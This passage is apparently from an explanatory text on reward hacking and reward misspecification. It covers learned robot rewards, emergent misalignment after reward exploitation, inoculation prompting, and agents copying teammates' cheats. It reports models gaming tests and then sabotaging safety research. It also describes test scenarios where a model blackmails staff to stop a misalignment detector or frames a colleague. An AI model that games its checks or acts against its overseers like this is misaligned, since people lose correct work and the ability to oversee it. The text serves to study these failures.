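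The overall figure hides this weakness because most failures were of another kind. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, which mostly made little progress. Robometer's AUROC against those others was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76 even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. On a second drawer layout, it usually did score wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 for separating the two, yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

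The other usual check is whether the success rate rises during training. It did, so a designer who watched only that rate would have seen steady improvement. The number of attempts that achieved nothing fell, but some of these ordinary failures became wrong-object failures instead of successes. In five training runs on the second layout, 302 test attempts changed from an ordinary failure to a success, and 189 changed to a wrong-object failure.

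### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that stays close to its starting point. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the initial policy produces attempt x, p(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the attempt's score. Suppose training maximises

Σ p(x) · r(x) − β · Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / p₀(x))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new mix of attempts has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement.

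At the maximum, nothing can be gained by shifting a little probability from one attempt to another. Adding probability to attempt x changes the objective at a rate of r(x) − β · log(p(x)/p₀(x)), apart from a constant, so this quantity must be the same for every attempt. It follows that

p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(k · r(x)), where k = 1/β

The number k is the strength of optimisation. When k is small, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r. If an outcome has an average score of r_c, and the average over all attempts is r̄, then

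new share of the outcome ≈ old share × (1 + k · r_c) / (1 + k · r̄)

The outcome therefore becomes more common if its reward r_c is greater than r̄, the average reward of the attempts it can replace, and less common if r_c is smaller. It can become more common even if its reward is lower than the reward for success.

An invented example has three outcomes. Success has a score of 0.7 and begins at 20% of attempts, opening the wrong drawer has a score of 0.6 and begins at 10%, and getting nowhere has a score of 0.1 and begins at 70%. The average score is 0.27, so both of the first two outcomes should grow. The exact formula gives:

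| Strength of optimisation, k | Success | Wrong drawer | Getting nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 43% |
| 5 | 68% | 21% | 12% |
| 10 | 84% | 15% | 1% |

At first, opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both become more common, replacing attempts that open neither. Once few of those attempts are left, success increases mainly by replacing wrong-drawer attempts, because it scores slightly higher. If the wrong drawer scored slightly higher instead, the success rate would rise to about 47% at k = 5 and then fall to about 21% at k = 20.

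Luo and colleagues saw this second pattern too, in a simpler set-up where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise for the policy. They ran the GRPO algorithm twice, with 64 attempts per evaluation. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A designer who monitored success would have noticed the drop.

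In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. The rule therefore correctly predicts the direction of both changes. It is less accurate about their size. It predicts that wrong-object failures rise by 7.2 points, but they rose by an average of 10.2 points across all eight Robometer runs, including three later repeats. The formula only reweights what the initial policy already does, while full training can also create new behaviour.

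### Predictions made before training

The rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. When it stacked the decoy, it was therefore doing so instead of stacking the target, so they compared the scores of those two outcomes rather than using the average over all attempts.

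With a decoy that was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, whichever cube it was. The rule then predicts more decoy stacks only when the decoy is in that position. The researchers recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it:

| Position of the target | Decoy colour | Predicted growth in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
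|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the true reward eliminated decoy stacks, so their rise to 69% came from Robometer. In the other two, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Success rose in the third arrangement because Robometer gave the blue decoy low scores and the policy chose the same position for both colours.

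The predictions depended on knowing which outcomes compete. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, so the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. Luo and colleagues avoided this error because they had studied how the initial policy chose a cube. A designer who knew the policy less well might not know which comparison to make.

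They turned the rule into a check a designer can run before training. The designer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the scores. In their experiments, this took between 120 and 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of a training run. The check's predictions were correct in all nine cases where they fully trained a policy, and they made seven of the nine predictions in advance.

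In the simpler set-up with fixed noise sequences, the formula also ranked the changes in wrong-object failures well across 26 settings, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Training on a visual reward model does not always cause the problem, since wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 settings tested there.

### On a real robot

Luo and colleagues then tested the drawer policies on a physical robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They did no further training on the robot. Each row below covers 120 trials:

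| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer with the repair described below | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. It is therefore fairly certain that they make this error more often, but unclear how much more often.

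### Putting the other objects back

The rule also suggests a repair. A wrong-object failure scores well because the frames show a drawer opening, so Luo and colleagues removed that evidence. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's record and moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position. They then rendered the eight frames again and gave them to Robometer with the same instruction.

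In these new frames, an attempt that opened the upper drawer looks like one that opened nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. These results were about the same as those from training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

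Producing the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, also failed. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore past states and a list of the objects the instruction names. A robot training in a real kitchen has no such simulator. The repair also hides side effects by design. If the robot opens both the middle and the upper drawer, the new frames show only the middle one open, so the reward does not discourage opening the upper one.

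### Failures inside and outside the data

Tien et al. and Luo et al. both found reward models that passed an accuracy test but still led to the wrong behaviour. In both studies, most test cases were easy, such as telling a competent attempt from a nearly random one. Training then favoured the cases that the model got wrong. A low average error gives little protection when an agent can seek out the exceptions (see the discussion of small errors).

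A designer could have found the drawer failure before training, because the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, which gave plenty of examples to score. The Reacher arm's extreme spinning, by contrast, was outside the data and appeared only when a policy trained on the learned reward. Luo and colleagues' check would probably miss such behaviour, because it can only compare outcomes that the initial policy produces and that someone has thought to label.

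Neither study shows how common these failures are in practice. Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which preference learning failed, and a program supplied all of their main comparisons, so the errors may differ from those that people make. Luo and colleagues fully trained policies on only two tasks, each with a plausible wrong object close to the right one. They did all the training in simulation, and their physical trials used one robot and one cabinet.

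Liang and colleagues even found the opposite in experiments on a real robot, where training with Robometer taught the robot to *avoid* moving the wrong object. The rule is consistent with both results, because the outcome depends on how the reward model scores the particular mistakes a policy makes. Liang and colleagues did not publish the scores needed to check whether the rule explains their result.

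## Does exploiting one faulty reward change behaviour elsewhere?

Rewarding a language model for cheating on a coding test might change its behaviour in unrelated conversations, because the model has learned from text in which people who cheat in one way often misbehave in others. By contrast, there is no obvious reason why a robot that learns to open the wrong drawer would also start dropping cups.

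The spread from narrow bad behaviour to bad behaviour in general is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

### Demonstrations of harmless cheating

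Insecure code is harmful in itself, so training on it may teach malice more directly than training on reward exploits does. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on low-stakes exploits. Each prompt states how the answer will be graded, the grading method has an obvious flaw, and the training answer exploits it. One task asks for a thank-you note and scores it by counting phrases such as "grateful". According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the trained models also exploited the grading in new tasks and in some cases misbehaved more broadly.

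This was supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce answers chosen in advance. The model didn't have to find the exploits, and it received no reward for them. The experiment therefore tests what happens once a model has learned to cheat, but not whether reinforcement learning would teach it to. Supervised training can push a model towards answers it would almost never give, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already tries. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that a model keeps some of its initial caution when it learns from its own attempts, and that training on other material bypasses this protection.

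### Exploits learned by reinforcement learning

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's own training, where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. The model learned about these loopholes either from its prompt or from documents in an earlier stage of training. Exploits earned reward, so training made them more common.

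The researchers then ran six tests outside the coding tasks. In some, they asked the model questions, for example about its goals. In others, they gave it a role and a chance to do harm. In one of these, a company is about to install a system that detects misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In another, the model is a trading assistant and can invent a violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role.

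Models that learned to exploit their rewards also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. The documents alone had not raised the misalignment score, so the change came when the models learned to exploit their rewards.

Three countermeasures helped:

- **Preventing the exploits.** A model that never learned to exploit its reward did not show the spread.
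- **Varied safety training.** Safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. More varied training worked better.
- **Permission.** When the training prompt described exploits as acceptable, the model still exploited its reward, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has started to use this method in training its Claude models.

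Dubiński and colleagues report the figures for the last two. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the model is closed and, as Eshuijs and colleagues point out, the paper gives few training details.

### Replications and null results

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the available exploits in the prompt. As the model learned to exploit the tests, its misalignment score rose. Models trained with permission to exploit the tests also learned to do so, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned the exploits.

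Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got weaker results. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, and revised the original grading because it had counted some confused or meaningless answers as misaligned. When the models learned about the exploits from documents, only the Olmo models went on to use them:

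| Model and run | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the first run's high average comes from a single test. The increase for Olmo 7B is also less certain than it looks, because the model became slightly more misaligned even when trained without loopholes. Giving the model permission to exploit loopholes had no clear benefit. In six runs with different prompts, the two role-playing tests showed the most misalignment when the prompt was meant to protect the model, but each prompt was used in only one run.

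Other experiments found no spread from exploits to broader misalignment. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned a wide range of exploits through reinforcement learning, without any documents or hints about them beforehand. They also exploited some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test both before and after training. Both models did become misaligned after supervised training on insecure code. OpenAI also found no misaligned answers when it ran two of the tests on a model from its own reinforcement learning, but this is weaker evidence because successful exploits were very rare in that training.

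Nobody has established why the results differ. The experiments used different models, exploits and ways of introducing those exploits. Details of the task can even reverse a trend. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Larger models exploited these users less in a therapy task (the rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in a general advice task (+0.81).

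### Why permission changes what a model learns

The permission method is called *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompt that requests or excuses the unwanted behaviour, and removes it once the model is in use. The exploit and its reward stay the same, so the reward alone cannot determine how the model generalises.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models have learned from text to associate exploits with misalignment, and that permission interrupts this association. As an invented illustration, suppose a model's behaviour is a mixture of a conscientious character, with a weight of 90%, and a dishonest one, with a weight of 10%. Without permission, the conscientious character exploits a test 1% of the time and the dishonest one 90% of the time. The dishonest character's share of all exploits is then

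(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

Rewarding exploits therefore mainly strengthens the dishonest character, which also affects other conversations. If permission leads the conscientious character to exploit the test 80% of the time, the share becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

This is close to the original 10%, so rewarding exploits hardly changes the balance.

Permission might also work because a prompt that already produces the behaviour leaves training less to change. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the prompts that best brought out a behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing the model from learning it. Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents learned little about crosses if they already went to red objects.

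The method can also protect against a spurious feature. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 2 or less. They then tested it on data with the pattern reversed. Instructing the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. But in another task, changing the wording from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the prompt much less effective.

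### Misalignment behind a trigger

A model trained with a prompt that permits misbehaviour may learn to misbehave when that prompt is present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with such a prompt and almost never without it. This separation is useful if the prompt never appears again, but a similar prompt might.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned, or 21.6% if the training answers came from another model. The two-character picture does not predict this, because the prompt had given the model an innocent reason for its wrong answers.

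In a different model, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's training used both the model's own attempts and written reasoning, which may be why permission worked better there. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised training, so they did not test this explanation directly.

Diluting bad training data can hide misalignment in the same way. When 90% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template.

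### Does teaching good character help?

Developers also train models to follow written principles, which might prevent the models from learning exploits. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught GPT-OSS-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for exploiting coding tasks.

The original model's exploitation rate on one set of new coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned the rules also learned to exploit such problems, even when training continued to reward them for following the rules. Monitors also caught a smaller share of these models' exploits. However, they exploited the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks less often than the original model did after the same training. Learning the rules first may therefore have reduced the spread of exploitation to tasks unlike the coding problems, even though it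 did not prevent exploitation of the coding problems.

### Cheating copied from a teammate

An agent can also start cheating without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the test and told agents to report any task that was impossible. Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna.

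Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work. This comparison could exaggerate the effect, because a problem on which one agent cheated may have been easier for others to cheat on as well. Vaid therefore also controlled what the record contained:

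| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

GPT-5.6-luna probably cheated often from the start because agents were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated when told this, and 4 of 68 cheated when not told. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts where it could see an accepted cheat.

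Agents seem to treat the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission to cheat, but the earlier cheat also shows them a method that works. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

This spread by example leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas a model that has learned through training to exploit its reward carries the change into new conversations. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,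 compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

The two routes can also combine. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models that interfered with the testing process, then showed ten of one model's submissions to agents without this training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit in 84.9% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Vaid found OpenAI's models more susceptible than Anthropic's, but the two studies used different model versions and exploits. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model, let alone all of a company's models, resists copying.

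### Agents with no notion of cheating

The agents in CoinRun and the original Boat Race experiments learned only from their own tasks. An agent that steps back and forth in Boat Race has learned which moves earn reward on that track. It may do the same in a similar environment, but it has never learned that this counts as cheating or that people who cheat tend to be dishonest. Telling the agent that the exploit is allowed would have no effect, because it could not understand the sentence unless it was trained to.

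Jose and Stastny's experiments support the idea that learned associations influence how reward exploitation spreads to other behaviour in language models. They first tried to weaken the existing association by training Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented exploits as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to describe exploits favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to exploit its reward, it was more misaligned than models that had not trained on the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36).

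Creating a new association was more successful. Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and then learning to exploit its reward, the model cited consequences much more often to justify its ethical judgements. Neither the documents nor the exploits alone had a meaningful effect on those judgements. The experiment used one model and one set of coding tasks, but it shows that the same exploits can change unrelated behaviour in different ways, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

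## How can one tell what caused a failure?

An agent that does its task badly may have a faulty reward, a wrongly learned goal or too little skill, and each needs a different fix. Three checks, made in order, can usually narrow down the cause. None of them requires retraining the agent, but the first must be set up before training starts.

### Record the task separately

First, the designer chooses a measure of the task that is not part of the training reward, and records it throughout training. For a delivery robot, this could be the number of parcels delivered to the right place. Without this record, reward hacking looks like success, because the training reward keeps rising.

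If the reward rises while the task measure falls, the reward is the most likely cause of the failure. If both are low, something is wrong, but these two measurements alone can't identify the cause.

The task measure is a stand-in for the true reward, so it can miss harm. In the drawer experiments, the success rate rose, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often. Counting particular kinds of failure as well as successes therefore helps. The measure also becomes less trustworthy if designers use it to choose among many trained policies, because they are optimising it too.

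### Compare the agent with a known good policy

The second check needs a policy that already does the task acceptably, such as a hand-written controller or a human operator. The designer runs this policy and the trained one in the same conditions and adds up the *training* reward for each, using the discount factor and time limit from training.

If the bad policy scores at least as high as the good one, the reward is at fault, because even a perfect learning algorithm would not favour the good policy. The two policies tie in Boat Race, and in Reacher the spinning arm scores 45.0 while the good policy scores 3.4.

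If the good policy scores higher, the fault is in learning or generalisation. To tell which, the designer can repeat the comparison in the training conditions. An agent that still scores lower there never learned the task properly, like the arm that never let go of its brick, while one that scores lower only in new conditions has generalised badly.

A good result from comparing two policies shows only that the reward ranks those two correctly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places an agent can go. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as it should, and the reward correctly ranks going to A above going elsewhere. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst place. Including some mediocre policies in the comparison would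 expose this error.

The check is also less reliable when the reward is a learned model, because the new conditions may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Finding one fault doesn't rule out the other, so the designer should repeat the check after repairing a reward.

### Move the suspected feature

The third check applies when an agent generalises badly even though its reward ranks the policies correctly. The designer puts the suspected spurious feature and the real goal in different places and counts how often the agent goes to the feature.

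The count means little without a baseline, since an agent can reach the feature by accident. It can also be ambiguous if two features are correlated. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be heading for the wall or simply moving right, and only the test with a permeable wall could distinguish the two.

If the agent doesn't follow the feature, it may have lost its skill, or it may be following something nobody thought to move. A useful control is to put the goal and the feature *together* in a new place. If the agent still can't reach them, it probably can't cope with the new conditions at all. A designer who doesn't suspect a particular feature can offer the agent many pairs of objects and record its choices, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* did.

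### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse robot has to bring parcels to a collection point, which in training was always beside a red door. The known good policy is a hand-written route planner. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Case A: training map | Case B: changed map |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered, trained policy | 4 | 1 |
| Parcels delivered, planner | 20 | 20 |
| Training reward, trained policy | 40 | 5 |
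| Training reward, planner | 25 | 25 |

In case A, the policy that delivers 4 parcels gets a reward of 40, while the one that delivers 20 gets 25. This comparison shows that the reward is wrong, so there is no need to move the door, and training for longer will not help.

In case B, the reward correctly ranks the planner first. Suppose the robot also matched the planner on the training map, so it learned the task there. The designer then runs 100 trials with the red door in random places away from the collection point. A robot wandering at random would reach the door in about 10 of them.

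If the trained robot reaches the door in 95 of 100 trials, its goal is wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the rate at which it reaches the door is about 89% to 98%, far above the baseline. The designer should train it with the door and the collection point in separate places.

If the robot reaches the door in 12 trials, the interval runs from about 7% to 20% and includes the baseline. The robot then shows no sign of heading for the door and has probably lost its skill on the new map. The control that places the door and collection point together would strengthen this conclusion.

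A count of 50 would be harder to interpret, because the robot might have several goals, like the maze-solving mouse that responded to both the cheese and the corner.

### Is the agent pursuing a goal at all?

A robot that walks to an empty corner may be trying to reach the corner or just repeating a routine. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a test that compares two explanations of a path, the recorded sequence of positions and moves. An *agent* pursues one goal from a list and usually makes a best move towards it. A *device* follows a fixed rule for reacting to its immediate surroundings. In the paper's grid world, the rule depends only on what is directly ahead and on the last move.

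Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path averaged over all the listed goals, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over all the possible rules. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The probability that something was an agent was about four in a billion when it ran in circles for 25 steps, because a simple rule explains circling well. The probability was 99.9% when it went straight to a magenta balloon.

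Short paths can be ambiguous. Suppose the parcel robot walks up the left edge of its five-by-five floor and then along the top to the empty corner. The calculation for the agent has three parts:

- On each of the four moves up, moving right would have been just as good, so the probability of these choices is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. On the four moves right there was only one best move.
- The test treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes the probability of eight best moves in a row 1/9.
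- The corner is one of 25 possible goals, so its share of the average is 1/25.

Multiplied together, these give 1/3,600. (The other 24 goals add very little.)

For a device, a reaction that occurs n times without exception has a probability of 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)). The robot went up four times with a free cell ahead, turned right once at the wall, and continued right three times. If we count its first step as following an upward move, a device would take this path with probability 1/35 × 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/2,800. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore about 0.44. The rule "go straight, and turn right at a wall" explains the path about as well as a goal does. Walls that forced the robot to take detours would make it much easier to tell the two explanations apart.

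Langosco and colleagues applied the test to a 20-by-20 grid with walls. They used four kinds of path:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | .9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | .9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | .0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | .9999 |

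A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path. The test correctly separates goal misgeneralisation, in the second row, from capability failure, in the third. But these cases were easy, because Langosco and colleagues generated the paths with a script instead of recording trained agents, and the script made the competent paths perfectly direct and the incompetent ones mostly random.

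The test doesn't scale, because someone has to list the possible goals and work out the best moves for each one. This is manageable for a 20-by-20 grid, which has up to 400 possible goal cells. It is harder in CoinRun, where the agent sees a screen image and its possible goals include "move right" and "touch the wall". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to define useful prior probabilities for goals, and that the computation soon becomes impractical.

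The answer can also depend on what the list leaves out. In one example in *Agents and Devices*, something heads for one balloon, then turns back and goes to another. If agents can switch goals, the path has a −log probability of 30.3 for an agent and 64.5 for a device, so the thing is clearly an agent. If they can't, the figure for an agent rises to 92.1, and the same path looks like a device's.

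### Looking inside a learned reward

When the second check points to a learned reward, the designer still needs to find out what the model rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* tested two tools for this. A *saliency map* shows which parts of the input affect the output most. It can be made by calculating how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by blurring one region at a time. A *hand-made transition* is an artificial pair of before-and-after pictures used to test a guess about the model.

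In the first experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a small grid. The correct reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a reward model on correct rewards from an expert's attempts, an easier task than learning from people's judgements.

Calculating the correct reward requires the *before* picture, because the agent hides the block once it covers it. But the saliency maps showed that the model relied almost entirely on the *after* picture. The researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule: give 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. Hand-made transitions supported the guess:

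| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many blocks | 1 | Negative |

The model gave full reward once the goal was gone. If the environment contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on this reward would go to that object and never reach a goal.

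Yet the fault did little harm in an environment with two goal blocks, where agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a block and slightly below 0 otherwise, so reaching a block was still the better option.

Saliency maps cannot distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. In the Atari game Seaquest, they showed that a reward model relied on the score display instead of the gameplay. When the researchers removed the display, the model's predictions became much noisier. Agents trained on those predictions scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746. Relative to the true reward, the learned reward therefore did no worse without the display.

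Hand-made inputs can also test models that read instructions. Luo and colleagues, for example, asked for the upper drawer instead of the middle one. Such tests can expose an error that someone suspects, but passing them doesn't show that a reward is sound. Detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one cannot show this either.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is available, as it is in a benchmark, a designer can compare it with a learned reward directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rewards rank policies the same way. A reward of 1,000 per parcel ranks policies exactly as a reward of 1 does. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 per parcel are almost equal, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

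Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores differences of scale and potential-based shaping, since neither changes which policies are best. The first step replaces each reward R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E means the average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently of one another. To see why shaping disappears, suppose someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and let m be the average potential. The three terms in the brackets then change by

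γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

which exactly cancels the addition. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC can detect reward differences that don't yet affect behaviour. In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best route when every move works as intended. If the floor is slippery, one of them makes a detour to avoid a cliff worthwhile. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, but someone who only watched agents on a dry floor might conclude that the rewards were the same.

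The result depends heavily on which transitions go into the comparison. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the real goal does. They compared it with two rewards learned from data:

| Reward | Distance, random policy's data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
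| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On data from a policy that moved at random, Mirage looked better than both learned rewards, although training on it was disastrous. Only data that mixed random and expert behaviour covered the spot well enough to reveal the problem. A reward model's accuracy is misleading for the same reason.

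Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but the limit can be very loose. For the parcel robot, with γ = 0.9 and all conceivable transitions weighted equally, the limit is at least 80,000 times the distance, so the theorem rules out complete failure only if the distance is below about 0.000006. Leaving out impossible transitions makes the limit much tighter.

Those impossible transitions also cause a practical problem. EPIC averages over random pairs of states, including pairs the agent could never move between. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward has no training data for such jumps, so its values there are inaccurate. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025), a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that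 moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper proposes a modified distance, SRRD, that works better when most transitions are missing from the data.

### A distance that depends on the environment

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) takes account of how the environment behaves. It ignores differences in scale and shaping, and also differences that average out over the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose a polished floor carries the parcel robot one cell or two, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 0 for one cell and 2 for two. Both average 1, so every policy has the same expected return under both. STARC treats them as equal, whereas EPIC does not.

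STARC is a family of distances. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define one of them as follows:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping or by the kind of redistribution just described, take the one with the smallest size. Call it c(R). The size, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
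2. Divide by the size to remove scale: s(R) = c(R) / ‖c(R)‖. (If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.)
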